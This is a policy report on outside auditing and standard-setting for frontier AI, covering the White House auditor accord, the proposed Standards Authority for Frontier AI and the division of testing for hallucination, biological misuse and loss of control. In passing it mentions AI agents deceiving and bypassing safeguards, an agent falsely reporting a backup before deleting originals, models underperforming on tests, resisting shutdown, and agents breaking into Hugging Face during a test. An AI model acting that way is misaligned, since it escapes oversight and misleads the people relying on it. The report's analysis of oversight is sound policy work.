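In September 2026, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed an accord with the White House in which they agreed to hire outside auditors. On 3 December, the White House announced dates for carrying it out. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the commitments.

| Deadline | What each company is to do |
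| --- | --- |
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own model-safety team, engage an outside auditor, and publish a plan and timetable for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum internal standards for the controls, and try to convene a committee of independent directors to check that it is keeping to the accord |

The commitments are voluntary and set no date for auditors to finish their work, so a company could meet its December deadline by signing a contract. They do not specify what qualifies an auditor, who accredits it, which models and records it can see, whether it publishes its findings, or what consequences follow a bad result. Each company apparently picks its own auditor, an arrangement that the clearinghouse would replace.

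The accord also does not specify which risks the auditor examines, and "model safety" could include all three. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, gives the White House's more specific wording on internal controls. These are to monitor models' alignment so that the models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", which describes loss of control. The published commitments mention neither biological misuse nor hallucination, so a company could leave both out of the auditor's contract.

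Each company can write its own "minimum internal standards", due in January, and need not publish them, so they are not standards in the usual sense. Six companies could adopt six different minimums, and an auditor could confirm that each company met its own without anyone learning which company was safest. The deadlines are also in an awkward order, because an auditor who starts on 31 December may have to wait a month for the company to finish the rules the auditor is supposed to check.

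## Which bodies should write the standards

Outside auditors need a standard to check against, but the White House accord leaves each company to write its own. Four kinds of body could write a common standard: formal standards bodies such as ISO, government institutes such as CAISSI (formerly CAISI), a self-regulator that AI companies set up and pay for, and independent non-profits such as METR.

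### How the four compare

The entries in this table are judgements, and individual bodies differ.

| | Formal standards bodies | Government institutes | Industry self-regulator | Independent non-profits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Speed | Slow, often 18 to 36 months | Months for guidance, but drafts can stall | Potentially fast | Fast |
| Expertise | Strong on procedure, uneven on frontier models | Strong, but in small teams | Strong, if developers lend staff | Strong in narrow fields |
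| Access to secret information | Poor | Best for classified information; companies choose what else to share | Best for company information | Depends on agreements with each company |
| Independence | No single company controls them, but large firms have more influence | Independent of companies, not of the government of the day | Weak | Fairly strong, depending on who pays |
| Power to enforce | None, unless a law or contract cites the standard | Usually none without new law | Over members only, unless a law makes membership compulsory | None beyond publicity |

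Formal bodies have the broadest membership. The ISO/IEC subcommittee on AI has 45 participating countries and 25 observers, according to *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, a 2025 Oxford paper by Roberts and Ziosi based on interviews with 50 experts on AI standards. The interviewees respected the procedures but described lopsided participation. One said that large technology companies pay people to spend 80 hours a week on standards, while civil society experts struggle to find five. A large company can also place staff on several national committees, each of which has one vote. Yet interviewees said that several frontier developers, including OpenAI, were largely absent. Industry may therefore have a lot of influence over formal bodies without contributing much of its knowledge of frontier models.

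*The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) considers government institutes well suited to this work because they have technical staff, a mandate to work with other countries and the standing to bring national experts together. They can also handle classified information. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* (June 2026) lists defence against CBRN threats and secure computing among the strengths a federal system could build on. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) explains that the blueprint would strengthen CAISI.

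But these institutes can be slow and unstable. NIST still does not appear to have finished AI 800-1 more than two years after the first draft, which is longer than some ISO standards take. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) reports that CAISI's director, Chris Fall, resigned in July 2026 after about three months. The administration had already replaced its original choice, Colin Burns, because he had once worked for Anthropic. If a past job at a leading developer disqualifies people, the institute will have trouble hiring anyone who knows frontier models well.

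Non-profits can work quickly and often have the right skills. METR spent a month in spring 2026 with unreleased models at four laboratories, according to Gadinis (2026) in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*. However, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy point out in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that outside evaluators get access only when a company allows it, under a non-disclosure agreement and one release at a time. An evaluator that publishes a harsh report may not be invited back. A self-regulator could require access in its membership rules, but the companies it judged would also fund it.

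### Settled problems and fast-moving ones

Roberts and Ziosi argue that formal bodies should write standards for "trailing-edge" (well-established) issues and leave "leading-edge" technical issues to more agile partners.

A standard for a shipping container can give the container's dimensions and performance requirements, and a factory needs little else to build and test one. A standard for advanced AI can't be that complete, because models change quickly and some of their properties appear only in use. Roberts and Ziosi therefore separate standards, which set out rules and processes, from specifications, which contain detailed technical requirements. For example, a standard might require a developer to evaluate its model, while a specification would supply the benchmark.

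Formal bodies are poorly placed to write the specifications because they work slowly and need consensus. Including more people can slow them further, since newcomers sometimes reopen questions the committee had nearly settled. Industry consortia and government institutes work faster and have more specialised staff. Under the proposed division, they would fill in the technical details of the formal bodies' higher-level documents.

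One of two alternatives Roberts and Ziosi consider is to let newer organisations replace the formal bodies, as the Internet Engineering Task Force did for internet standards. But internet companies needed common standards for their products to work together. An AI developer can sell a model that hallucinates even if no standard exists, so it has less reason to help write a strict one. Formal bodies already have certification systems and links to governments, which can provide some of the missing incentive.

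The other option is for formal bodies to speed up. ISO and IEC already have fast-track procedures, including one that lets an outside organisation submit its own specification for approval. Roberts and Ziosi think these are still too slow and that their lighter scrutiny makes it easier for companies to shape the standard in their own interests.

The interviews were about fairness in language models, which Roberts and Ziosi do not present as representative of AI governance in general. Fairness is unusually contested, so other risks could be easier to standardise.

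### How the division fits hallucination and biological misuse

This division suits hallucination well, although applying the Oxford argument here, as with biological misuse, goes beyond what its authors tested. A formal standard could define false and unsupported statements, require testers to count abstentions and safety refusals separately, and give the formula for penalising wrong answers. These elements are unlikely to change much during three years of drafting, but the questions and judge models would change. Artificial Analysis needed a new version of AA-Omniscience after less than a year. A consortium could supply the questions and judge models through a benchmark and replace them as often as necessary.

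Formal bodies should also find it easier to write standards for hallucination than for fairness. One interviewee explained that a standard based on an American rule of thumb for detecting discrimination would be illegal to use in the United Kingdom. Countries disagree less about whether a court decision exists. Choosing the confidence threshold is still a value judgement, which a formal body could leave to sector regulators.

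Some parts of biological misuse are also settled enough for formal bodies to standardize, although the issue can seem too new for them. DNA suppliers have had a common screening protocol since 2009, and rules for storing secret test questions or checking assessors' qualifications do not need to change with every model. Hallucination and biological misuse therefore both include work for a formal body and work for a faster partner.

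The Oxford argument leaves out secrecy. It sorts issues by how settled they are, but a good biological test could stay the same for ten years and still be unsuitable for ISO, because ISO sends its drafts to dozens of countries. The partner for biology needs secure facilities and vetted staff as well as speed, which rules out most consortia and favours government institutes. Unfortunately, Roberts and Ziosi found that formal bodies' relationships with those institutes appear weak, whereas two outside organisations, MLCommons (an engineering consortium that develops benchmarks) and the Partnership on AI, already have formal links with the ISO/IEC subcommittee.

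The standard would also have to name the specification. If it only told developers to use "a suitable test", two companies could conform with tests of very different quality, which is the weakness of ISO 20688-2 on DNA screening. ISO documents can cite a dated version of another document, which never changes, or cite the document without a date, which automatically brings in each new edition. A benchmark cited by date would soon be too easy, but an undated citation would let the partner tighten or loosen the requirement without a vote by the countries that approved the standard.

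For hallucination, a dated reference with a yearly update might work, because outsiders can inspect each new version. For biological misuse, an undated reference to a government institute's confidential test is probably the only practical choice. The institute's staffing and independence would then matter more than the wording of the standard.

Such partnerships would have some existing work to draw on. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compares developers' own safety frameworks with international risk management standards to find where they agree and differ. INCITS 594202x, the American project on frontier risks, will be an early test of whether a formal process can keep up with this work.

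### From Hassabis's proposal to the Standards Authority

In summer 2026 the heads of three leading developers each called for outside oversight of frontier models. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compares their proposals by the institution each took as a model. Dario Amodei of Anthropic chose the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), Sam Altman of OpenAI chose the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind chose the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private organisation that regulates American brokerage firms. The industry pays for it, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, oversees it.

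| Plan | Government's role | Power over models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Amodei's "FAA for AI" | A federal agency runs it | Can block a release from the start |
| Altman's "IAEA for AI" | The United States leads an international forum | Certifies countries and companies, with access to models and markets as leverage |
| Hassabis's "FINRA for AI" | Federal oversight of a standards body that industry mostly funds | Voluntary review, later a condition of sale in the United States |
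| The administration's option | The body reports to the SEC | Undecided |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | None | Not set out |

Hassabis's *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* gave the most detailed account of how a standards body might work. The body would set benchmarks, and any model that scored above certain thresholds would count as "Frontier-class". Developers would share such models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the assessment had proved reliable, models would have to pass it before deployment in the United States. The board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers.

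The body would update its tests perhaps every quarter, or six to 12 times in the 18 to 36 months that an ISO standard often takes to develop. It would design its first tests in consultation with the developers and later write secret tests of its own. Federal agencies and the national laboratories would help with tests relevant to national security. If the risks became serious enough, the body could also coordinate a slowdown in development.

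Hassabis published the proposal on 14 July and wanted the body running "before year-end", as Axios reported in *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Within days, Bloomberg reported that the administration was considering a similar body, in a story carried by Claims Journal as *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). According to the story, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop the plan and the White House chief of staff was reviewing it. The administration had not settled what the body would test or who would pay for it.

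That plan stalled. The White House had drafted an executive order, but Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed it, according to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information. Gold's *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (2026) also mentions reports that Zuckerberg had advised President Trump against an industry standards body. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government did more.

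OpenAI confirmed in mid-September that it was working with Google and Anthropic on an idea that came from Hassabis's proposal, according to Digital Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies planned to proceed without government oversight. The group's tentative name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, or SAFA, according to Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026).

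李 lists four planned jobs for SAFA. It would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting safety and security incidents, work out how developers should carry out their earlier voluntary commitments, and accredit auditors. The working group had not decided whether SAFA should test models itself. Some members wanted more testing than CAISI could afford, but nobody had settled how SAFA and CAISI would divide the work.

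The people under discussion for senior posts included Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state, and Arati Prabhakar, a science adviser to President Biden. Possible scientific advisers included Beth Barnes, who runs METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and advises CAISI. The group had not approached everyone on the list, but the names suggest that the same few experts might serve an industry body, a government institute and a non-profit. The three would then be less independent of each other than they look.

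The companies hoped to launch SAFA by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, but do not appear to have announced a launch as of early December. If it starts in 2027, the auditors that companies must hire by 31 December under the White House accord will begin work before SAFA can accredit them. Governments may also act first. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported in November that California had proposed emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside laboratories.

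### Why the idea has support

Hassabis's proposal won praise from people who rarely agree. Kahn lists Microsoft's chief executive Satya Nadella among its supporters, and Elon Musk called it a good starting point. David Sacks, President Trump's former adviser on AI, generally opposes regulating technology but thought the proposal was better than direct government regulation.

One reason for this support is that the alternative in 2026 was improvised government intervention. US export controls led Anthropic to disable two models temporarily in June, and OpenAI made significant changes to a model at the government's request. Both companies thought the government had overreacted. A standing body with published tests would at least let developers know the rules before they finished a model.

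The legal scholar Kevin Frazier, whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026), makes a fuller case for delegating to private experts. He argues that the government has less AI expertise than the developers, that it changes its rules slowly or applies them arbitrarily, and that its institutions are poorly suited to the investment that evaluation research needs. Other countries might also accept an independent system more readily than one run entirely by the US government.

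Nguyen and colleagues dispute that last point. They expect allied governments to be reluctant to let an American body funded by industry set international standards, and would reserve seats for those governments. This seems right for biological misuse, since a country that could suffer an epidemic has an interest in how strict the tests are.

### Competition and open models

Critics see a risk that safety rules will protect the largest companies. *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026) describes this concern and cites Aidan Gomez, chief executive of Cohere, a smaller developer. Axios notes that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers and security teams to get through a complicated certification process, while start-ups and open-source developers do not.

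A more serious charge is that such a body would be a cartel, a group of competitors who agree to restrict competition, for example by limiting what they produce. Three rivals that jointly decide who counts as a frontier developer, what tests a model must pass and when everyone should slow down would have some of the powers of a cartel, even if they used them only for safety. The power to call a slowdown is the most sensitive, because antitrust law ordinarily prevents competitors from agreeing to delay products.

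Hassabis's proposal partly answers these objections. It exempts models below the frontier, puts open-source representatives on the board and lets any organisation qualify as a frontier laboratory. A bill that Senators Banks and Schiff backed in July would exempt developers from antitrust law when they share information about threats. According to Mills, the exemption is narrow, so it would probably not protect an agreement to slow down. Government supervision would have helped answer the cartel charge, but the current plan does not include it.

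SAFA's membership rules were also undecided in September. 李 reports that Meta and many developers of open models would probably fall outside the first round of assessments, though their models could come under the standards later if they became capable enough. This would spare smaller companies the cost of assessment, but it would leave out models whose weights anyone can download, for which safeguards against biological misuse are weakest. If those developers also have no vote, they may eventually have to follow rules their competitors wrote.

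A sensible compromise would be to give open-model developers and outside scientists votes from the start, and to base the duty to test on a model's measured biological capability. Dangerous models would then need testing whoever made them, and a small company with a weak model would be exempt.

### The record of financial self-regulation

FINRA's record is mixed. Kahn reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly accused it of favouring the firms that fund it. Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, said that its fines were too low and that some large firms found it cheaper to pay them occasionally than to comply. FINRA can label high-risk brokerages "restricted", but in the first year it labelled none, although SLCG Economic Consulting thought that at least 13 deserved it. SLCG advises law firms that bring securities cases, so it has some interest in finding FINRA lax, but it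 used public records that others can check.

Graham Steele (2026) draws on finance to argue in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader...* that self-regulatory bodies can play a narrow role but cannot replace public oversight. Nguyen and colleagues compare industry-funded testing with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated their debt. FINRA tries to limit such conflicts of interest by having more public governors than industry ones, but Nguyen and colleagues warn that the public governors' own interests can shift over time.

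These examples do not prove that a government agency would have been stricter with the same firms. But FINRA has legal authority, a federal overseer and the power to fine its members. SAFA reportedly has no federal overseer or defined enforcement powers, so FINRA's failures probably understate the problem. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, accepted the practical case for starting with voluntary rules but said, in remarks Kahn quotes, that there must be a clear path to mandatory ones.

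Nguyen and colleagues propose that only neutral funders pay for the specifications that define "safe" and "tested". Companies could pay for shared testing equipment, and independent institutions would run the evaluations. Any agreement would commit a company to provide both funding and access to its models, including unreleased ones, for several years, so that it could not quietly withdraw either.

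Gadinis proposes international accounting standard-setting as a better model than FINRA. The accounting profession set up an international committee in 1973, which he describes as a club for its first quarter-century. The SEC refused to recognise the committee's rules unless it changed. In 2001 it became a board of full-time members who gave up their ties to accounting firms and were paid by a foundation they did not control. Since 2009, securities regulators have been able to veto appointments to the board but have not controlled its rules. More than 140 jurisdictions now require the board's standards.

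The committee's final design is encouraging, but it took a long time to reach. The committee changed because a regulator had something the committee wanted. No American agency has comparable leverage over SAFA today, and none will unless Congress makes recognition of SAFA's standards valuable.

FINRA also runs an arbitration service for investors with complaints against brokers. Hassabis's proposal and the reported plans for SAFA borrow the part of FINRA that suits catastrophic risks, but neither includes a similar service. It would be of little use against biological attacks, but it could help people who lose money or receive bad treatment because of a hallucinated answer.

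### The constitutional question

Frazier warns that private regulation faces constitutional barriers that its advocates may not fully acknowledge. One likely barrier is a 1930s doctrine that limits Congress's power to let private groups regulate other businesses. Courts have usually allowed such arrangements when a government agency keeps the final decision. In 2024, a federal appeals court temporarily barred FINRA from expelling a brokerage before the SEC could review the decision. An AI body that could keep a model off the American market would raise the same issue, and a developer eager to release its model would have good reason to sue.

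More government supervision would answer that objection but create another. Gadinis argues that since the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter* in June 2026, every federal agency except the Federal Reserve answers to the White House. If the SEC oversaw an AI standards body, the president could dismiss the overseers, and might then press for lenient treatment of a favoured company or harsh treatment of a critic. The decision matters less for NIST, which was already part of the Commerce Department.

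SAFA largely avoids this question because the government gives it no power, but it also has no legal means to make a reluctant company comply. Much like the accounting model, a private body could write the standards, and Congress or an agency could decide separately whether to require them. This would work for a public hallucination standard, which legislators can read. For biology, most officials could not see the contents of the test they were endorsing, so they would need advice from people with clearance who did not write it.

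### One body or several

None of the main proposals covers hallucination, biological misuse and loss of control equally. Hassabis would test for biological threats, deception and attempts to bypass safeguards, which covers biological misuse and much of loss of control, but he does not mention hallucination. Amodei wants audits of cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, according to Coin Insider. Someone therefore has to decide whether a frontier body should also cover hallucination. Few sources discuss this directly, so the arguments below are this report's analysis unless a source is cited.

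A single body could use the same testers, secure computers and reporting formats for all three risks. The statistical methods are the same, and few people can run a model properly and notice when it is performing below its ability. Nguyen and colleagues call talent the scarcest resource and want to make evaluation a profession with its own career path.

A single body would also give developers one set of demands. If three bodies each wanted 30 days with a model before release and reviewed it in turn, the reviews would take 90 days. Simultaneous reviews would be quicker, but the bodies might still ask for different versions of the model or give conflicting instructions. One might reward a model for answering more biology questions correctly while another wanted it to refuse them. A single body would have to settle that conflict itself. It would also be less likely to miss cases that separate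 bodies might each leave to another, such as an AI agent that falsely reports making a backup and then deletes the originals.

The first argument against a single body is that the risks require different expertise. A lawyer who can judge whether a court decision supports a claim has no special knowledge of virology, and neither the lawyer nor a virologist may know how to test whether an agent will resist being shut down. A single body would therefore need separate departments, and much of the saving would then come from sharing offices and software, which separate bodies could also do.

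Secrecy is a more serious difficulty. A body that handles both public hallucination tests and confidential biological ones may apply the stricter rules to everything, because officials are rarely punished for withholding harmless information. Nguyen and colleagues warn that national security restrictions tend to expand when nobody defines their limits. They recommend three levels of disclosure from the start: public ratings, findings that only the developer sees, and classified details. They also note that a body with early access to every leading model would be an attractive target for spies, which is a reason not to concentrate more access and information there than necessary.

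A single body would also probably give most of its limited attention to whichever risk was in the news. 李 links the urgency behind SAFA partly to the incident in which OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, which is a loss-of-control problem. Hashim and colleagues report that Representative Lori Trahan's updated bill, the FRONTIER Act, adds a category of catastrophic risk from AI that improves itself. Hallucination causes frequent but mostly smaller harms, so the body would struggle to staff work on it after an incident like the Hugging Face break-in. Nguyen and colleagues make the related point that the public will not trust a body that measures only what companies and security agencies fear.

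On balance, sharing the reporting rules and separating the tests seems better than either extreme. Nguyen and colleagues would divide the work by function, with different institutions for specifications, equipment and evaluations. Dividing the tests by risk as well would give something like this:

| Task | Hallucination | Biological misuse | Loss of control |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Definitions, report formats and rules for assessors | Formal standards bodies | Formal standards bodies | Formal standards bodies |
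| Writing and updating tests | An open consortium, with experts from each sector | A government institute, with biosecurity non-profits | Government institutes, with non-profits such as METR |
| Deciding what result is acceptable | Sector regulators and professional bodies | National governments | National governments |

An industry body such as SAFA could still pay for shared equipment, collect incident reports and hold its members to their promises. It should not decide what result is acceptable for any of the three, because its members would be setting the limits on their own products.

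This arrangement needs someone to pass results between the testers. If a consortium found that a new model made far fewer mistakes in biology, the government institute would need to know before the model's release so that it could repeat its misuse tests. Only the developer is certain to have both sets of results. A shared reporting standard could therefore require the developer to notify the institute within a few days and to name the person responsible.
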